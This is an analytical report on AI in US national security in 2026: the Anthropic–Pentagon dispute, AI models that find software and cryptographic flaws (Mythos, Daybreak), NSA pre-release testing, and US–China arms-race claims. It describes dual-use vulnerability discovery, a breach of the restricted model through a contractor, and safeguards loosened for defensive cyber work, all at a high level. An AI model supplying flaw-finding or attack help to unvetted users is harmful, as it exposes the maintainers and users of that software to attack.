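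On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no questions broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Until it does, the Pentagon's ban stands despite Anthropic's victory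 in California.

### How much the Pentagon depended on Claude

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after announcing the ban. Tillipman cites Washington Post reports that Claude was proposing targets through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The military confirmed only that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Post also reported that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

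The anonymous claims about dependence fit what the government did in public. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. He would have had little reason to do either if officers could have switched models within days.

The war also helped the Pentagon in court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

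In May the Pentagon made agreements with other suppliers. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved away from Anthropic's models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Palantir work, including Maven, had moved "months ago". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had set a 180-day deadline, which ran out on 1 September, so the move was slightly late. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", as relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This suggests that the move was more or less complete, though he did not give a date.

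The Pentagon therefore did depend on Claude, but only for a fairly short time. It replaced the model inside Maven within months and kept Maven itself, so Palantir may be much harder to replace than any company whose models run on its software. But a few months is a long time in a war, and if Anthropic had been able to withdraw Claude in March and had done so, officers might have had to manage without a tool they had come to rely on.

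Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending a ban in court when he said this, and he gave no test results. He was more convincing when he called relying on a single model a mistake, because he was criticizing his own department. Any supplier could fall behind its competitors or go out of business, even one that never argued with the Pentagon about ethics.

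### Who should decide?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government answers for its wars to voters, who can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The government also often has secret information that a supplier lacks. Soldiers need to know before a battle what their equipment will do, and a supplier that sets two limits today may add a third next year. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stresses this uncertainty and argues that a company may refuse to sell to the government, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on.

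The best argument for Anthropic is that a developer has seen its model fail in ways a customer may not have, and should not have to sell it for a job it thinks the model will do badly. Limiting the military to lawful uses is also a weak safeguard where lawmakers have not yet addressed what AI can do. Hegseth's claim that the company wanted "veto power" over military operations is hard to accept, because Anthropic had left the Pentagon free to do almost everything outside the disputed uses and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

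Michael described much broader limits on CNBC, where he said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management applications". But RedState, in an article sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that Anthropic had allowed weapons development, and in Lin's account of the negotiations the only limits left were those on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The two principles can usually be reconciled. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Thayer agreed that a company may refuse to sell. Much of the legal fight was over the penalties the government imposed after an ordinary failure to agree. The principles conflict only when the buyer already depends on the product, because a refusal can then affect a battle. The Pentagon and its suppliers therefore have good reason to agree on limits before officers start to rely on a model.

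Tillipman objects to leaving these questions to contracts at all. A contract binds only the two parties, who can change it without public debate, as Altman and the Pentagon did over a few days. A law passed by Congress could bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Such a law would also address the complaint that unelected executives are setting the rules.

Without such a law, a company's refusal stops the Pentagon only if its rivals refuse too. Suppose each possible supplier has a 70% chance of refusing a particular military use of AI. With one supplier, the Pentagon has a 30% chance of getting what it wants. With four suppliers that decide independently, there is only a 24% chance that all of them refuse, so the Pentagon's chance rises to 76%. In practice, suppliers do not decide independently, because each knows that a competitor may take the order. Altman told employees that at least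 one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

Hegseth had made much the same point to Amodei when he mentioned the Pentagon's other vendors. OpenAI's deal gave the Pentagon another frontier supplier on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Anthropic could still refuse to let Claude be used in ways it objected to, but the Pentagon could buy another company's model for those uses.

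Anthropic's refusal did have some effect on its rivals. OpenAI's first version had no surveillance clause. The company added a modest one after complaints from employees and customers, who could point to Anthropic's refusal as a clear alternative.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It had warned that the government's actions might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but Lin blocked many of those actions in March. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Google had been in a similar position when it left Project Maven. A start-up that sold mainly to the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

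## AI models that find software weaknesses, shown to governments by their makers, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. Because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software, the company did not put it on general sale but first gave it to organisations that could fix the flaws. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk five weeks before the announcement. By 19 April the National Security Agency (NSA), part of his department, was using the model anyway, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

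### One skill, two uses

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something its owner did not intend, such as reading private files. Defenders and attackers look for flaws in much the same way, but defenders then write a correction, called a patch, while attackers write code that exploits the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos's skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software. A developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but a request to check a program for flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief.

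Who gets such a model first therefore matters a great deal. Suppose it can find 100 serious flaws in a program, and the maintainers can fix ten a week. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers start with 100 flaws. If the maintainers get it six weeks early, attackers start with 40. The head start is worth less if customers are slow to install the patches.

Anthropic's announcement was a warning to software companies, because other developers would probably have similar models soon. It was also a safety disclosure, since the company published its test results. But a company that calls its model dangerously good at finding flaws also tells banks and software firms that the model is very good at work they pay for. This kind of warning may therefore bring in sales, whereas a warning about a drug's side effects usually reduces them. Anthropic did give up income by holding Mythos back,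 which makes its warning more credible.

### The first users of Mythos

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Beyond the free use, it charged by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The price was $25 per million tokens a customer put in and $125 per million the model produced.

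Mythos had already found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws, and he called the restriction necessary. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model that customers could not buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Glasswing later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the project uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks.

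Anthropic could not describe most of these flaws in public without helping attackers. This resembles the disclosure paradox that troubled the Wright brothers, but it is easier to solve. The company can show each flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who can tell whether it is real. It can then publish the details after they have fixed it.

The restriction on Mythos soon failed at least once, when unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

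### "A national security moment"

In May the Pentagon was using Mythos to look for flaws while removing Anthropic's other products, according to a Reuters report cited in Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won't Be DOD Vendor* quotes the CTO, Emil Michael, explaining this apparent contradiction at a conference that month. He called Mythos "the first of many" such models and a "national security moment". He said Anthropic would not be a vendor to the department, but the whole government had to find out what these models could do and use them to repair its own systems, and would do the same with OpenAI's.

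Michael's distinction makes some sense. If the Pentagon declines to buy a model for planning operations, it still faces the danger that an enemy will get a similar one. A programmer can also check a reported flaw before changing anything, so the model's mistakes do less harm. The distinction is harder to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might sabotage its own models, because a model that searches military software finds that software's weaknesses. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told the same conference that the government should be cultivating its relationship with Anthropic, not damaging it.

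### Daybreak and NATO's 300 billion tokens

OpenAI responded to Mythos with a programme called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open but still carefully controlled. Mark Tarre's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general models, with safeguards adjusted so that they refuse defensive work less often. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for more sensitive jobs, such as researching new flaws and confirming that attackers could exploit them.

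On 27 August OpenAI joined Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. On 1 September it said its coming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and that only trusted testers would get the strongest abilities at first. Two days later it expanded the programme, promising $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, local governments, small banks and similar organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the company wants them to use the subsidised access within six months, and that 2,000 organisations and workspaces already have approval.

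Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to reassure investors and governments at once. The warnings may still be true. Many of the letter's signatories mainly buy AI rather than sell it, and utilities with old systems and few security staff clearly need help. But OpenAI sets the price of its own models, so $1 billion of access probably costs it much less than that, and some of the utilities will become paying customers.

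The best-known figure for Daybreak comes from the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which gives NATO's core institutions access to it. The agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*. A model working through a long task may reread its material at every step, so a token count can make the amount of work look larger than it is. If the model rereads 100,000 tokens of code and notes at each of 50 steps, it uses five million tokens on one task. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover about 60,000 tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of them found a flaw. The agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, said it would study its use to control costs and compare competing products, so it still seems to be working out what the service is worth.

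European agencies have published much better evidence, which Help Net Security also reports:

| Agency | Software | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Programs that EU institutions use | Four flaws, all now fixed |
| ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions' networks | 27 software projects | About 84 of 88 possible flaws were real |
| CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team | The operating system on MikroTik's network equipment | Six flaws, with fixes released |

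The software's maintainers, not OpenAI, judged the 88 possible flaws. CERT Polska's researchers directed the work themselves, tested the findings on real equipment and confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks they had already seen. These results show that the models help skilled people find real flaws, but not that OpenAI's models are better than others, because ENISA and CERT-EU used several companies' models. The agencies had probably discarded weaker findings before asking the maintainers, so the models' false-alarm rate may be higher than 5%.

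### The NSA's voluntary tests

In early May officials were already discussing whether the Pentagon should test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that month but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected. He signed a narrower version on 2 June, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

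1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may together choose the partners that get early access.

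The order does not authorise the government to require a licence for new models. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that although developers can refuse to hand over a model, they cannot refuse the label, which depends on a secret test they may be unable to see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

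Ten days later the Commerce Department used its power outside the voluntary scheme to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone, as Jeremy Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In late June the government let about 100 American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. It lifted the controls on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Shakeel Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's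 advanced AI models* (2026).

After the action against Anthropic, its competitors may not feel free to decline a voluntary test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how that action affects companies' willingness to comply. It also warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that thieves may target the model details the government collects.

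The White House said on 3 August that it had finished designing the scheme, but would not reveal its contents or say when companies would start using it (Ana Maria Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all the models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

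The NSA has no model to sell and is expert at breaking into computers, so its test should be more reliable than a developer's. But it also spies on foreign governments, and it can no longer use a flaw once it has reported it and the flaw is fixed. Outsiders also can't learn much from a secret result. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy, arguing that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start in attack and defence, not to certify models as safe. If so, other buyers should not be reassured by the fact that a model has been through the process.

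### AI and cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Governments and companies are slowly replacing older methods with "post-quantum" ones, which should also resist future quantum computers.

In July Anthropic announced that Mythos had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum standard. ITWeb reports that the discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that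 anyone could check the HAWK result by running the code for a few hours. The AES result was harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

Anthropic's next results caused more alarm. In November it privately showed cryptographers several papers on the mathematics behind two existing post-quantum standards, and rumours spread that AI had broken encryption. It published the papers on 30 November. The main paper describes a quantum method that beats earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than 20 cryptographers, judged that the method fell far short of breaking the standards, according to thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

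On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The instructions include recording where each system uses older methods and planning to replace hardware (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). The agency had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, or to confine it to small teams working closely with the agency. The reason was another discovery, which Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called new and valid (HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*).

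Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, and were unrelated to the November papers. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also brought forward the replacement of their own older cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. Because this takes money and effort, it is better evidence than the statement alone that they take the problem seriously.

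### Who should know first?

Restricted access works best when a few people can fix a flaw before others find it. Old cryptography would take years to replace because it is built into an enormous number of devices, and the companies would have to protect their findings throughout. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies' security could stop ordinary hackers but not foreign spies. If spies stole the methods, they would know more about the weaknesses than most defenders.

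Open publication lets far more people check a result. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought July 2026 was an excellent time for AI to get good at breaking codes in public, because the world was still choosing replacements for its old ones. HAWK's quick withdrawal supports his view. Some critics also blamed Anthropic's weeks of secrecy for the panic in November, though Mallory Knodel, in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), puts more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting. The case for publishing is much weaker when a method would work against systems that people still use. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade can protect messages they have already copied.

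A government can order its agencies to upgrade, and it may know what foreign spies have already discovered. But government control can hurt defenders, as it did in June, when Anthropic's customers in allied countries lost access to Mythos along with everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They had a commercial interest in continuing the research, but two companies had found weaknesses separately, so a third probably could too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats their statement as a sign that the research was continuing despite the NSA's request.

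The cryptographers' review group asked AI companies to share their failures as well as their successes, including which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent on each. This would help engineers decide which systems to trust. Sharing this information would be difficult for the secret findings, though, because a list of the systems that had resisted attack would hint at which ones had not.

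## The argument that a rival will buy first: the United States and China, 2017–2026

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. In November 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, still put China six months to a year behind, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

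Schmidt might reply that the United States stayed ahead because it took such warnings seriously, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips from 2022. That could be true, but the same reasoning lets someone selling AI keep making the same forecast whatever happens.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as chairman. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. It cited China's national plan, research, and engineering talent. It recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025.

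Schmidt still owned a large stake in Alphabet and had invested in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sold software to the Pentagon. The commission also included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so Congress was getting advice on how much AI to buy from people whose companies sold it. Those four companies later shared the Pentagon's cloud contract. This does not show that they won it because of the commission, since few other American companies could have supplied cloud computing on that scale.

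Soon after the commission's interim report, Pascal and Hwang (2019) objected to this way of thinking in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They argued that a mix of competition and cooperation with China would serve American interests better.

### Palantir's warnings

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has argued for speed in several ways. In August 2024 he asked whether China, Russia and Iran thought America was strong enough to fear, Fortune (2024) reported. He later told CNBC that "either we win or China will win", according to GuruFocus' *Palantir CEO Warns of AI Arms Race With China*. In September 2026 he warned that being left behind in AI might endanger a country more than the technology's harmful effects, according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026). These claims are mostly about how bad it would be to lose, and they give a buyer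 little evidence of what China's forces can do.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has a large financial stake in the argument. He has sold about $3 billion of Palantir stock since 2020, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Semafor, and the company was worth $412.5 billion in early November 2026. That month he told investors that AI was dividing institutions into "haves and have nots". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) points out that this story supports the share price, since governments that think they are running out of time may sign contracts sooner. Investors repeat the argument too. The venture firm a16z, which has backed Anduril and Shield AI, interviewed Karp at its Washington summit and published the interview as *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026).

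Karp told Semafor that he was not "primarily money driven", and he may well believe everything he says. But even a sincere warning is no evidence about China if the speaker would give it whatever China did. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, comes close to doing that. Toh and Ayoub quote his claim that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of regulation and bureaucracy. In July 2026 he said power supply and opposition to data centres were more pressing problems than Beijing, according to *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026). Both statements could be true, but he could use either to argue for removing obstacles and building faster.

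Karp also argues that Palantir's products prevent war, because an adversary will know how much pain they can inflict. Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* quotes him saying so to investors in November 2026. For this to work, the adversary has to know what the software can do. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that countries can count each other's ships and aircraft but cannot easily compare algorithms. He thinks this could make war more likely, since two countries may disagree about which is stronger.

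### What the AI and chip companies ask for

OpenAI sent policy proposals to the White House in March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, R1. OpenAI warned that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws and the right to train models on copyrighted material. Both would save it money even without Chinese competition. Anthropic's proposals that month called for stricter controls on chip exports to China and faster use of AI in government. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for encouraging talk of an arms race abroad while emphasising safety at home.

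Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on these competitors, but it was describing its own records, so its claim is much better evidence than a general warning. The claim does not show what the Chinese military can do, however.

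Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), "simply can't rely" on American chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were under American export controls. These requests indicate that the PLA wanted the hardware, though they do not prove that it received any.

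### Two executives in Detroit

On 17 November 2026 Tyler Sweatt, head of the military software company Second Front Systems, told a business forum in Detroit that people increasingly realised that "if you don't act now, it will be existential in the near future". He and Gary Steele, chief executive of Shield AI, wanted the Pentagon to move faster (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’*).

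Steele expected Shield AI's autonomous fighter to fly within two years of its conception. Osmonbekov contrasts this with the F-35, whose development began in 2001 and whose first production aircraft flew in 2011. The comparison overstates the new aircraft's advantage, because an F-35 prototype flew in 2006 and a first flight usually comes years before a usable weapon. But Steele's explanation for the faster schedule, that testers can take more risks with no pilot on board, is plausible.

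Investors valued Shield AI at $28.8 billion and Second Front at $1.2 billion. They had put a record $37.9 billion into defence technology in the previous quarter, and Sweatt expected their demand for returns to force many companies to merge within six months. A faster Pentagon might therefore decide which companies survived.

### How Chinese companies sell to the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies won the most valuable contracts. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. Many of the 243 probably have informal ties to the state.

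These companies have much the same commercial motives as American start-ups. A small public contract can lead to invitation-only work, which may pay better than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also get subsidies. iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of a speech-recognition company, won 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech. Tengden, whose founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state institute, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. Two regional governments had invested in Tengden, so the drone was only partly a private venture.

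Private companies also won most of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so contractors can adapt the models and run them on military computers without the developer's help. If a Chinese developer objected to a military use, as Anthropic did, it could not withdraw a model it had already published. One of the biggest contractors, 100 Trust, advertises its Chinese-made components. American export controls probably help the company, because they give the PLA a reason to avoid depending on foreign chips.

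### What the PLA's notices show

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many asked for ways to detect American ships and submarines or counter American satellites, so the PLA was clearly preparing for a possible war with the United States. It also wanted software to support officers' decisions, partly because it doubted their judgement. Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

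The 2,090 award notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That average is roughly an eighth of what the Pentagon first committed to each of its four frontier AI suppliers. From May to December 2024 the PLA published 1,249 award notices, 20% more than in the same months of 2023, and their total value rose by 12.5%. These figures suggest steady growth from a low base, but they exclude secret contracts, which may be much larger, and do not show whether the products worked.

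The evidence on DeepSeek is thinner. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had seen.

Chinese military researchers also have doubts. In papers that the Jamestown Foundation cites, they report that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that some tests used too few cases to be reliable. Others worry that officers will lose oversight of decisions they cannot trace. These criticisms are fairly credible because the researchers work for a military that is trying to use the models.

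In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations weapons conference, Chinese diplomats also urged major powers to keep humans in control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The PLA was soon asking suppliers for targeting software, much as the Pentagon expanded Maven while publishing principles for responsible AI.

### Why American purchases rose

The Pentagon may be buying more military AI and drones because suppliers pressed it to, because officials saw what China could do, or because they learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The wars explain the drone purchases best. Michael said the United States had been "caught flat-footed" by drone warfare in Ukraine. He said the country made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has about 500,000 in stock.

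The wars also explain much of the demand for older kinds of weapon. *Pressure mounts on US defense executives to boost weapons production* (Renshaw, 2026) reports that executives were under pressure to make more missiles and interceptors because long conflicts had used up so many. This is almost the opposite of suppliers pressing armed forces to buy.

China's progress is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy some things, such as protection for ships and satellites that the PLA is trying to find. It was also the official reason for the Replicator programme. But the public evidence mostly shows what the PLA has requested, so outsiders cannot tell how large a threat the Pentagon's purchases were meant to counter.

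The Pentagon may have given three million people access to a chatbot because millions of civilians already found these tools useful at work. That is a simpler explanation than supplier pressure, which may also have contributed, since the companies offered cheap trials and advised on strategy. Neither China nor the wars explain the decision.

Suppliers can also influence how officials interpret a war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the campaign against Iran showed that AI is central to American warfighting. Michael called the military "quite conservative" in its use of AI and said that target selection relied more on human investigation. A company selling targeting software has a reason to exaggerate AI's role, while Michael had a reason to play it down because people were asking about its part in the bombing of the Iranian girls'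 school.

Better records could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier pressure | Orders follow sales meetings, even for products with no record in war | Dated notes of meetings and early drafts of requirements |
| China's capability | Orders follow new intelligence and fill the gaps it reveals | Declassified threat assessments |
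| Lessons from wars | Countries with no Chinese rival buy similar things at similar times | Other countries' orders, by product and month |

Suppose American spending on small drones triples in three years, while it doubles in similar countries that do not expect to fight China. Recent wars, including the one in Ukraine, affect all of these countries and could explain the doubling. China, suppliers or something else would have to explain why American spending ended up 50% higher than if it had only doubled. The comparison would be misleading if the other countries bordered Russia, because they would have more reason than the United States to learn from Ukraine. Historians could use the Admiralty's notes to judge Mulliner's part in the 1909 scare, but the Pentagon's equivalent records are mostly secret.

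### Is it an arms race?

The New York Times' *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026) describes an escalating global arms race in AI. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, expects AI to reorder military power and wants the United States and Europe to reverse the decline of their defence industries.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre rejected the term "arms race" for military competition in AI. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals to both raise military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4–5% a year after inflation, and an arms race means more than 10%. American defence spending on AI research was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. In 2025 Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and spoke of an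 "adoption competition", won by the force that learns to use the technology best.

Scharre's spending argument has weakened since then. The American defence budget rose by more than 13% in 2026, or about 10% after inflation, according to Toh and Ayoub. The $54.6 billion that the Pentagon wants for autonomous warfare in 2027 would be more than 5% of a trillion-dollar budget, although much of it would pay for airframes and explosives. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project* reports that the administration put the request in a separate bill that will be hard to get through Congress. China's announced defence budget grew by only 7.2% in 2025, so the two countries together still do not meet Wallace's test.

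Wallace's definition also excludes growth with domestic causes. If lobbying or the war in Ukraine explains most of the American increase, the increase does not count as an arms race with China, however fast spending grows. Other measures do not settle the question either. An article from the think tank CEPA warns that there are so many AI statistics that people can support any story by choosing among them carefully.

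The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race for two other reasons: AI has no finish line, and a leader's progress can help its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its methods, but the model's success showed competitors what was possible, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can start one, because each country takes the other's investment as a sign of aggression and invests more, much as in the earlier example of two states that both buy because of a false report.

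This may be happening, but it is hard to show that the talk caused it. China published its AI plan before Schmidt's commission existed, and the PLA would want to counter American ships and satellites whatever anyone in Washington said. Chinese planning documents that cited American speeches or contracts as reasons to buy would be much stronger evidence.

Scharre doubts that there is a race, but he worries that believing in one could lead armed forces to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Officials cut those tests even though no rival was about to field a similar aircraft, and fear of falling behind China would add to the pressure.
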